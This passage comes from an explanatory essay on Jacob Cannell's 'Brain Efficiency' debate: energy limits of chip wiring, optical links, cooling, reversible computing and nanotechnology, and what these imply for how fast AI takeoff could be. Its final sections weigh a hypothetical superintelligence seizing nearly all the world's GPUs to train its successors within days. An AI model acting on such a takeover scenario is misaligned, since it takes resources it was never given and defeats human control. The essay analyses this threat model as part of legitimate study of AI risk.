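The lowest figure is consistent with the Landauer limit, since it comes to about 40 eV for the whole millimeter, well above the 1 eV that Cannell requires for a reliable bit. The disagreement is over whether a signal must use that 1 eV once or at every nanometer.

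Chips use high voltages because of their transistors. A normal transistor needs about 0.5 volts to switch reliably, but a signal in a wire needs only about 0.0007 volts to stand out from the noise. Designers use the same voltage for both because it is simpler. The energy lost in a wire rises with the square of the voltage, so Byrnes calculates that wires lose about a million times more energy than they need to.

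Cannell replied that his model predicts the capacitance. One electron per volt for every 1.23 nanometers, the electron's wavelength, comes to 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per meter. He considered the chance that this value matched by coincidence negligible. But spxtr, a physicist who works on nanoelectronics, noted in the prize discussion that the choice of length was arbitrary. The spacing between electrons in copper, about 0.2 nanometers, would have given a different answer. When Cannell later modeled larger wires, he used the average distance an electron travels between collisions instead. Using different lengths for different kinds of wire makes the data easier to fit, so the match is weaker evidence for his model than he suggested.

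### Evidence from real cables

Cannell said he would change his mind if someone found an ordinary wire at room temperature that used clearly less than 2 fJ per bit per millimeter. The comments contain several candidates.

| Cable | Energy, fJ per bit per mm | What the figure includes |
|---|---|---|
| 10-gigabit Ethernet, 100 meters | up to 5 | electronics at one end |
| 40-gigabit copper cable, 15 meters | about 0.8 | electronics in the cable |
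| Coaxial cable, 100 meters | about 0.05 | calculated loss in the cable only |

Cannell found the 40-gigabit cable himself. It seems to meet his test if it reaches full speed at that length, but he thought it roughly agreed with his model. Spxtr calculated the coaxial figure from the cable's listed losses and a standard formula for the most data a noisy channel can carry. Cannell answered that real equipment for such cables uses 1 to 5 fJ. Spxtr pointed out that this includes the electronics at each end, so it is weak evidence about the wire itself.

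These cables are evidence against a universal limit for wires, but they are far too thick for a chip, and most have sophisticated error correction at both ends. Cannell's numbers are still about right for nanometer-scale wires driven by ordinary transistors, as Byrnes accepts.

### Light and cooling

Light can carry a bit a long way with little loss. *Brain Efficiency* accepts this but argues that optical parts are too bulky for short connections, because light's wavelength is about 1,000 times an electron's. An analysis from a group at Berkeley describes how optical links could reach 1 fJ per bit. Cannell's figures for wires imply that such links would save energy beyond a threshold distance of 6 to 60 micrometers. However, Byrnes knows of no plan for replacing nearly all the wiring on a chip with optical links.

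The gain from better links also has a limit. Even if wires used 90% of a chip's energy, eliminating their losses would make the chip only ten times as efficient. Further progress would need better transistors.

Cannell's argument about heat was weaker. He calculated that a brain shrunk to a hundredth of its radius, using the same power, would reach about 3,750 kelvin. That calculation assumes that the brain loses heat only by radiation, but brains lose most of their heat to blood, and chips lose most of theirs to air or liquid. One critic calculated that water flowing at 100 meters per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square meters could remove 400 megawatts of heat. Cannell estimated that a brain-like computer running at a gigahertz, a million times faster than a brain, would use 10 megawatts.

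### What Cannell conceded

By the end of the debate, Cannell had narrowed several of his claims:

- He regretted calling the wire limit "fundamental", and agreed that he should have said the brain is near the limit for conventional computation.
- He accepted that waves in a cable, or electrons in carbon nanotubes, could carry a bit with much less energy than his limit for wires, though he expected them to be bulkier or slower.
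- He agreed that the brain is nowhere near the limits of active cooling, and said that he would now clarify that part of the essay.
- He agreed that millions of human-level AI systems thinking 1,000 times faster than people would be transformative, even if their hardware were no more efficient than the brain.

He continued to model a wire as a row of tiny computers, and he did not accept that small, fast wires could become much more efficient.

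According to the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023), the prize went to Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil, who also worked on GATE and the CMOS estimate. Gietelink Oldenziel judged entries on whether they brought new technical arguments to the debate, so the result doesn't show who was right.

### Are much better computers possible?

Cannell agrees that physics allows computers many orders of magnitude more efficient than the brain. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he says Yudkowsky was wrong if he meant that a machine could match the brain on a millionth of the energy with no serious drawbacks, but right if he meant only that the brain is far from the limit for reversible computers. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay supports the first reading, since he explicitly writes there that a much faster brain would not need reversible computing.

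Even on the second reading, Cannell's conclusion about takeoff doesn't follow, because hardware could still improve enormously if a superintelligence could build good reversible computers quickly. Cannell replies that such computers would be larger, slower and more sensitive to noise. An ordinary chip erases small errors at every step, but in a reversible one they accumulate, and correcting them requires erasing bits, which uses energy.

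Recent work hasn't removed these drawbacks. Amir's superconducting memory bit, for example, saves no energy once refrigeration is counted. Companies such as Vaire Computing are trying to make reversible circuits from silicon, which would avoid the need for a new manufacturing industry.

### Could AI design them without long experiments?

Yudkowsky's one-week scenario assumes that a superintelligence could work out most of the design by thinking, with very few experiments. His example is now somewhat less convincing, because AI has been able to predict the shapes of most proteins since about 2020 and this has not led to molecular factories. He was imagining a far more capable AI, but predicting shapes was evidently not the main obstacle.

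Low-voltage switches show how long it can take to get from sound physics to a product. Byrnes lists several ways to build them:

- Tiny blocks that change shape under a voltage could squeeze each other and so raise a wire's voltage just before it reaches a transistor.
- Mechanical switches could open and close by physical contact.
- Other switches could rely on quantum tunneling or magnetism.

He thinks at least some of these would work in principle, and a few exist as laboratory demonstrations. A Berkeley center received $50 million over ten years to work on the problem, yet commercial chips still use ordinary transistors. The remaining difficulties, which include parts that stick together, unreliable switching and manufacturing cost, are hard to solve without physical tests.

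Cannell is even more skeptical about nanotechnology. He argues in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* that living cells are close to the best possible self-replicating machines, because they copy DNA with nearly the minimum energy. He concludes that the most practical nanotechnology would resemble biology and produce something like a warehouse of brains in vats, which would need years of training.

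This argument is weaker than it looks because a computer, unlike an organism, doesn't have to build copies of itself from materials found nearby. Cannell makes a similar point when he explains why jet aircraft and chip factories can do things that living things can't. So biology is a poor guide to what engineers could eventually build, although this doesn't show that they could build it in a week.

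### Does takeoff need them?

Most of Cannell's critics thought the physics hardly mattered for takeoff. Byrnes pointed out that if an AI matched a human while using 1,000 times the brain's power, or 20 kilowatts, its electricity would cost $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour, which is less than the minimum wage. A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* added that a superintelligence could simply build a brain the size of a factory. Several others compared the brain to a bird, which flies very efficiently but can't carry passengers across an ocean.

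Cannell replied that energy limits how many human-level AIs could run. If each used 20 kilowatts, the world's entire power output would support only about 250 million of them. But he agreed that chips would run out long before electricity did, and that takeoff would need far fewer than 250 million AIs.

Cannell's own limits restrict the amount of thinking per joule, but they still allow very fast thinking. *Brain Efficiency* estimates that a computer as efficient as the brain would use about 10 kilowatts if it ran 1,000 times faster than the brain. At 10,000 times the brain's speed, it would use about 100 kilowatts. In an hour at that speed, it would do more than a year of human thinking, and the electricity would cost about $10.

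In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also put less weight on new hardware. They note that transistors switch billions of times a second, while neurons fire at most hundreds of times. Even if imitating one neural signal took a thousand switching steps, existing hardware could run human-quality thought about 10,000 times faster than a brain. They mention better hardware only as a further advantage.

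Their calculation leaves out the power needed to move data. Cannell estimates that reading a brain-sized network from a GPU's memory at normal brain speed takes 300 kilowatts, so running it 10,000 times as fast would take 3 gigawatts, as much as several of the largest data centers. Developers can spread this power use across about a thousand copies by running them at once on the same weights. Existing hardware is therefore better at running many minds than one very fast mind, unless a much smaller network can do the same thinking.

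Cannell's stronger argument against a takeoff lasting days is about training. In 2023, he estimated that the world had fewer than a million high-end GPUs, which together could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. He assumed that human-level AI would take 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and that each further level would take ten times as much. If human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP, an AI that took over all of those GPUs could not quite train one successor in a week.

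That limit has loosened without any new kind of computer. In AI 2027's compute forecast, the world's AI compute grows 2.25-fold a year. If it has grown at that rate since then, it is now about 18 times larger, and the first successor would take roughly half a day and the second about five days. An AI would still have to seize nearly all the world's chips and train across them efficiently, which Cannell considers unlikely. Better algorithms could also reduce the compute needed for each level, and the AI would then need neither most of the world's chips nor a new kind of computer.
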